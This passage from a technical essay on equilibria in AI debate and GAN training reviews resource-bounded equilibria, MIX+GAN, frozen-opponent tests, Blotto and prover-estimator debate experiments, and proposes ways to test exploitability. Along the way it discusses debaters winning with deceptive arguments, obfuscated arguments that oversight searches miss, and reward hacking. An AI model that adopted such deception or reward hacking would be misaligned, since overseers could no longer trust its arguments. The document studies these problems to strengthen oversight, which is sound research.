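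In debate, a local equilibrium would therefore be weak evidence about whether a debater could learn a new deceptive argument. The argument might require many weights to change together, with no benefit until most of them have changed. A different model, or the same one retrained from scratch, could also find it without passing through the weights in between.

If the players can mix, this problem disappears in principle, because in a finite game every local equilibrium in mixed strategies is an ordinary equilibrium. A generator at 120° that could gain 1 by moving to 0° can instead play 0° with a probability of 1 per cent. This small change to its mixture increases its payoff by 0.01. But the generator still has to find the better network before it can add that network to the mixture.

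### Ruling out only what a search can find

*GANGs* (Oliehoek et al., 2017) defines a resource-bounded equilibrium, in which each player has a fixed procedure for looking for a good response, such as training a new network for a limited number of steps. The players are in equilibrium if neither player's procedure, run once against the other's mixture, finds a network that does better than that player's current strategy. Local equilibrium is similar to the special case in which the procedure searches only small changes.

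Their algorithm, Parallel Nash Memory, builds such an equilibrium step by step. It starts with one network per player and searches for a better response to each. It adds what it finds to a payoff table, solves the small game in the table exactly, and searches again against the resulting mixtures. If both searches always succeed, the two-critic debate could go as follows:

| Round | Debater | Critic | Debater wins | What the searches find |
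|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O1 | D1 | 0.1 | O2 wins 0.9 against D1 |
| 2 | O2 | D1 | 0.9 | D2 holds O2 to 0.1 |
| 3 | O1 or O2, evenly | D1 or D2, evenly | 0.5 | H wins 0.6 |
| 4 | H | D1 or D2, evenly | 0.6 | nothing better |

The process has to end because computers can represent only finitely many networks, and each successful search adds a new one. So a resource-bounded equilibrium always exists in mixed strategies, at least if the search always gives the same result for the same mixture.

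The published algorithm stops when the two players' new responses earn no more in total than their current strategies. This is safe if each search returns the best network in a fixed set, as the proof assumes, but gradient training may not find the best network. If the debater's search finds a gain of 0.2 and the critic's search returns a network 0.3 worse than its current mixture, the total gain is negative and the algorithm stops, even though the debater could improve. Checking each player's gain separately avoids this.

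One objection is that almost any pair of networks is an equilibrium if the search is weak enough, and every pair is if the search never finds anything. In the example, if the critic's search fails to find D2, the process stops in round 2 with a debater that lies and wins 90 per cent of the time.

Oliehoek and colleagues don't address this objection directly, but they prove that a resource-bounded equilibrium is an ordinary ε-equilibrium if both searches always come within ε of a best response. The concept becomes more demanding as the searches improve. They present the concept as a description of where training ends with the available resources, and they recommend treating a failed attack as showing robustness only against attacks that use no more computing power.

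This is a reasonable answer for comparing training methods, but it is less useful to an overseer than it may seem. One usually can't check whether the theorem applies, because best responses between networks are generally too hard to compute. An obfuscated argument could be false even if no feasible search turns up a refutation.

The result of a random search also depends on luck. In the 2018 experiments, each search trained a new network for 750 steps from random starting weights. The algorithm ignored unsuccessful searches and ran for a set number of rounds. Suppose a profitable deviation exists and each run has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Twenty independent runs would all miss it 12 per cent of the time, and it would take 44 runs to reduce that chance to below 1 per cent. An opponent who could do a thousand runs would almost certainly find it. A claim of resource-bounded equilibrium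 is therefore useful to an overseer only if the overseer knows how hard the trainer searched and the model's real opponents can't search much harder.

### Existence and guarantees compared

The table assumes networks of limited size with capped weights and a continuous payoff.

| Concept | When it exists | What an overseer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | not always | no permitted network does better against the current opponent |
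| Stackelberg | always in zero-sum games; otherwise ties may leave only an approximate one | the leader has the best guarantee that any single permitted network can give |
| Proximal, with *λ* above 0 | in some Wasserstein GANs, but not in all | the leader has that same guarantee, and limited retraining of the opponent is enough to make deviations unprofitable |
| Local | not always | no small change of weights helps, but a large one might |
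| Resource-bounded | always in mixed strategies, if weights have finite precision and the search is deterministic | the players' own searches find nothing better; if they always come within ε of the best response, the pair is an ε-equilibrium |

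## What training experiments show

When a training run never settles, the game may have no equilibrium between single networks of the permitted size, or it may have one that training fails to reach. Arora and colleagues constructed a game that has an equilibrium, but best responses never reach it.

### A cycle in a game that has an equilibrium

The game is a larger version of the circle game, with real data again at 0°, 120° and 240°. The generator now sets three angles and produces each point with probability 1/3, and the discriminator averages three bumps. The game has a pure equilibrium in which the generator puts one point at each real position and the discriminator centres one bump at each. The generator then matches the data, so the payoff is 0 against every discriminator and the discriminator can't gain by changing. Each real point has a score of 1/3 and no point on the circle has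 a higher one, so the generator can't gain either.

Suppose all three generated points start at 0° and the players take turns switching to their best responses. The best place for each bump is a real point that the generator has left out, either 120° or 240°. With three bumps and two places, at least two bumps must share a place. If two are at 120° and one is at 240°, the score is 2/3 at 120° and 1/3 at 240°, so all three generated points move to 120°. The bumps then move to 0° and 240°, and the generated points follow them again.

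Arora and colleagues prove that this never stops. The three generated points always coincide and move to a different real point in every round. The payoff is 1/3 after each of the discriminator's moves and −1/3 or −2/3 after each of the generator's, while the value of the game is 0. They compare this behaviour to mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image.

Small gradient steps wouldn't help from this starting point. Three coinciding points have identical gradients, so they would always move together, but they must separate to reach the equilibrium. An even mixture of the generator's past settings can still reproduce the data almost exactly, although each setting alone produces a single point. This works if the ties between 120° and 240° happen to send the generator to all three real points equally often.

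### Training mixtures of GANs

The main experiments on equilibria in GANs date from 2017 to 2021 and are now mostly of historical interest. Arora and colleagues followed up their theorem on mixtures with a training method, MIX+GAN. It trains *T* generators and *T* discriminators that share an architecture but not their weights. It also learns a probability for each network, *a*<sub>i</sub> for the generators and *b*<sub>j</sub> for the discriminators. The payoff is the average over all pairs:

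$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_i\,b_j\,F(w_j,\theta_i).$$

Memory limited *T*, the number of networks on each side, to about five, and five on each side makes 25 pairs. Some of the probabilities tended to shrink towards zero during training, so Arora and colleagues added a penalty for uneven ones.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with the Inception Score, which is high when an image classifier recognises the generated images confidently and the images cover many classes:

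| Images from | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| One DCGAN | 7.16 |
| One DCGAN with five times as many parameters | 7.34 |
| Mixture of five DCGANs | 7.72 |
| One Wasserstein GAN | 3.82 |
| Mixture of five Wasserstein GANs | 4.04 |
| The real dataset | 11.24 |

The mixture beat the larger single network even though Arora and colleagues tried 27 combinations of training settings for the larger network. We would expect this if an approximate equilibrium required mixing. But a network with five times the parameters has roughly enough capacity for five generators and a selector, so limited capacity may not explain the result. The larger network may have been harder to train, or its convolutional architecture may have been poorly suited to implementing a selector.

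The Inception Score also measures the quality of images, not how much a player could gain by switching. A stacked GAN without mixing scored 8.59 in the same comparison, well above the mixture of five. In the birthday test, a mixture of three DCGANs produced no more variety than one. The theorem gives no reason to expect an equilibrium with five generators either, because the number of generators it requires grows with the number of weights in the discriminator. MIX+GAN therefore provides evidence that small mixtures can improve training, but little evidence about whether single networks have an equilibrium.

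### Freezing the discriminator

Farnia and Ozdaglar tested more directly whether trained GANs are in equilibrium. They trained three kinds of GAN on two datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA), for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more steps.

In all six runs, the generator's payoff improved quickly while its images became unrecognisable. The discriminator had apparently learned to judge only images like those the generator was producing at the time. Once the discriminator stopped adapting, the generator could find images that scored well without looking like digits or faces.

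This proves that none of the six pairs was in equilibrium, since a single profitable deviation is enough to rule that out, but the games may still have equilibria. The game with payoff *xy*, for example, has an equilibrium that its players never reach. If we freeze *y* at 1 partway through training, the minimiser can lower the payoff without limit by reducing *x*, so the frozen-opponent test gives the same result in this game too.

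Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the test with their proximal payoff, which lets the discriminator respond subject to a penalty. Before each generator step, the discriminator took 50 optimisation steps from its trained weights. The payoff and the images stayed about the same in five of the six runs. In the sixth, a Wasserstein GAN trained on faces, the payoff still fell, but only a third as far as before. These pairs were thus close to local proximal equilibria, and the discriminator's ability to respond kept the images realistic.

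Training with the proximal payoff from the start also raised the Inception Score of all four GANs tested on CIFAR-10, in one case from 2.52 to 4.23. However, this method used 20 discriminator optimisation steps per generator step, compared with five in ordinary training, so some of the improvement may come from training the discriminator more.

### Learning to play Colonel Blotto

The best experimental evidence that a single pair of networks can approximate an equilibrium comes from a much simpler game, Colonel Blotto. Gidel and colleagues trained two networks to play it with equal armies and three battlefields. A strategy divides an army into three fractions that add up to 1, one for each battlefield. To make gradient training possible, the researchers replaced the jump between losing and winning a battlefield with a smooth curve.

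Any fixed division can be beaten in the original game. For example, an even split, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), loses two battlefields to (1/2, 1/2, 0), and an army concentrated on one battlefield, (1, 0, 0), loses two to (0, 1/2, 1/2). A good player must therefore vary its division unpredictably. Each network took 16 random numbers as input and turned them into a division, so the same weights could produce many different divisions.

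The networks were tiny, with four hidden layers of 16 units, or about 1,100 parameters. To measure exploitability, Gidel and colleagues drew 5,000 divisions from a trained network and used gradient ascent to find the division that did best against them. Exploitability and the size of the gradients both fell during training, on average over 40 runs. The network learned to avoid both splitting evenly and concentrating on one battlefield.

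This measure is more informative than an image score because it approximates the gain used to define equilibrium. It also covers opponents of any size. Some single division is always a best response to a fixed distribution of divisions, so a larger network could do no better. Gradient ascent might miss that division, but this would be easy to check with only three battlefields, because there are just 5,151 possible divisions in steps of one per cent.

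The result is much better than the theory guarantees. With its constants set to 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem of Gidel and colleagues covers only opponents with about one parameter when the large network has 1,100. Their proof also requires a single random input instead of 16. So, at least in this game, a pair of networks can do well without being as large as the proof requires. Blotto with three battlefields is an easy case, though, because two free numbers describe a strategy, while a debater has to choose among vastly more arguments.

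### Training prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou trained the prover and the estimator from separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with a billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test on passages that are often several thousand words long. As in the theoretical protocol, the prover split its answer into subclaims and the estimator assigned each a probability. At the end, a stronger language model acted as the oracle and checked the last claim several times, and the majority vote decided the result.

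Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator was updated in every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the oracle's labels (0 for false, 1 for true). The prover was updated only every fifth iteration, so at most 20 times, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout, though with fewer extreme values than in an untrained pair. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative. Its distance from the original model barely changed, which suggests that training had little effect on it. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and got similar results. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with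 the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 0.5.

Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient training can learn, not just a problem of scale. They support this by matching each of the theory's assumptions (accurate probabilities, stable arguments, best responses and a reliable oracle) to a failure in the experiment: the probabilities didn't become more accurate, the subclaims drifted off topic, the prover barely adapted, and the rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

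All four failures could also have simpler causes. A model with a billion parameters may be unable to divide a claim about a long passage into sensible parts, and 20 updates may be too few to teach it. The paper's limitations section attributes much of the result to limited computing power, small models and shallow debates, which is hard to reconcile with calling the failure structural. The larger models also failed, which is better evidence for Guan and Hou's view, but the 8-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 iterations, which took four days.

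The estimator's results are especially hard to attribute to the game. It learned from the oracle's labels, and the prover hardly changed, so its task was close to ordinary supervised learning from a fixed source of examples, which doesn't require an equilibrium. If the estimator still failed to improve, the likely causes are noisy labels, too few examples or a model that was too weak.

Training on labels also changes the game. In the theoretical protocol, the estimator's objective is to reduce the prover's reward, and a person judges only the final claim. Here the estimator's objective was to agree with the oracle, so the game was no longer zero-sum. Even if training had converged, the result might not have been an equilibrium of the original game.

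A prover that stays close to its starting point hasn't converged to any equilibrium, although the paper's abstract describes degenerate strategies and "non-informative equilibria". This training setup didn't work, but the experiment doesn't show whether an honest equilibrium exists for networks of this size or whether longer training would find one.

Guan and Hou's plan for future work could help answer the second question. They suggest making the oracle's labels more reliable, training the estimator separately until it is well calibrated, and then freezing it while the prover learns. Training the prover against a frozen estimator is an ordinary optimisation problem, so if the prover still fails to learn, a missing equilibrium can't be the reason.

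### Adding noise to a debate

Another way to deal with cycles is to add randomness to the players' responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study this in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* using regret, the difference between what a player earned over many rounds and what the best single strategy would have earned. If both players in a zero-sum game have low average regret, their average play is close to an equilibrium. Their latest strategies may keep changing, so this method finds a mixture of strategies rather than a pure equilibrium.

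Suppose a player has access to an oracle that returns the best response to all the opponent's past moves. A player who simply follows it is predictable, and the opponent can take advantage of this. The remedy is to add random noise to the payoffs before asking for the best response. With *N* possible strategies, this brings the average regret after *T* rounds down to the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}}.$$

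For 500-token replies from a vocabulary of 100,000, ln *N* is about 5,756. If the unspecified constant is 1, reducing the average regret to 0.1 would take about 576,000 debates, which is tiny compared with the number of possible replies. But real debaters don't have such an oracle, because training a network may not find its best response.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to debates between language models, on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY. Only the debaters could read the passage, and gpt-3.5-turbo-16k played both debaters and the judge. After each round, the judge gave the debaters its probability for each answer. In the control condition, the debaters and judge always chose the most likely next token. The other conditions added noise to the probabilities the debaters received from the judge, let the debaters sample their tokens, or did both.

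With both kinds of randomness, the judge chose the correct answer more often than in the control condition (*p* = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because the test was one-tailed and the experiment compared three conditions with the control. A standard correction for three comparisons would require *p* to be below about 0.017. The experiment didn't train any weights, and the models didn't play repeatedly to reduce their regret. The result suggests that some randomness may make debates more useful to a judge, but it doesn't show whether the debaters were near an equilibrium.

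The more recent *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does train the debaters, using rewards from a weaker, frozen language model that judges the debates. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well. Unlike training on games with fixed rules, this method doesn't need a known correct answer. Freezing the judge also keeps the payoffs fixed, which makes it easier to ask whether the debaters are in equilibrium. But a debater can hack its reward less and still be easy for a new opponent to beat, so exploitability has to be measured separately.

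### How to separate the two explanations

An experiment could combine the frozen opponent of Farnia and Ozdaglar with the exploitability measurements of Gidel and colleagues. Researchers would start with a debater and a critic that have trained against each other with a fixed judge. They would freeze the critic and train new debaters against it from several starting points until the debaters stop improving. They would then freeze the original debater and train new critics against it in the same way.

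Suppose the original debater wins 50 per cent of the time. If the best fresh debater wins 70 per cent against the frozen critic, and the best fresh critic holds the frozen debater to 40 per cent, the gains of 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 0.3. If the fresh networks are best responses, this total is at least as large as the minimax gap, so a total near zero would mean that an approximate pure equilibrium exists and that training has found one. A large total could mean either that no such equilibrium exists or that training failed to find it, because some other pair of networks might have a smaller total.

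The fresh opponents should come in several sizes, for example a quarter of the original size, the same size and four times as large. Only opponents within the size limit count against an equilibrium, but a larger one can reveal a weakness that the others missed, such as a new deceptive argument. Researchers can then train a network of the permitted size to imitate that argument. If this network succeeds, the original pair was not in equilibrium.

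The next step is to replace the frozen network with a mixture of its saved checkpoints, using the payoffs between checkpoints to set how often each one is used. New opponents must be trained from scratch against this mixture, and perhaps for longer, since a varied opponent may be harder to learn to beat. Otherwise the mixture could look stronger than it is.

A mixture that is harder to exploit than any single checkpoint still doesn't settle the question. In the debate with two deceptive arguments, suppose the final critic can expose only O1 and an earlier checkpoint can expose only O2. Either a lack of capacity or forgetting during training could explain this. The way to find out is to train one critic to imitate both checkpoints, each on the deception that it can expose. The best fresh debater would then win at the following rates:

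| Frozen critic | If the network has room for one skill | If it has room for both |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Even mixture of the two checkpoints | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One network of the same size, trained to imitate both | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| One network of twice the size, trained to imitate both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only the third row differs. If the imitation works at the original size, a single network could have played the better strategy, but the original training failed to find it. If it works only at twice the size, limited capacity is the more likely explanation. If it fails at both sizes, the imitation training may be at fault, so the result is inconclusive.

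The experiment also has to show that its searches are good enough. Researchers can test this by planting a known weakness in a critic and counting how often new debaters find it. If each run has a 90 per cent chance of finding it, five independent runs will all miss it once in 100,000 times. Natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so this estimate could be optimistic. The final comparison should use new questions, because the best of many opponents may have done well on the old ones partly by luck. With 1,000 debates, the margin of error on a winning rate near 50 per cent is about 3 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gain of 0.1, but not the gain of 0.00125 that mattered in the prover-estimator example.

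Testing both sides with a single checkpoint, a mixture and an imitator, against opponents of three sizes with five starting points each, would take 90 training runs. If each took as long as Guan and Hou's largest run, running them one after another would take 360 days. Starting with Blotto or a simplified poker game would take less computing time. An exact best response is easy to compute in those games, so we could also measure how often the trained opponents fail to find it.
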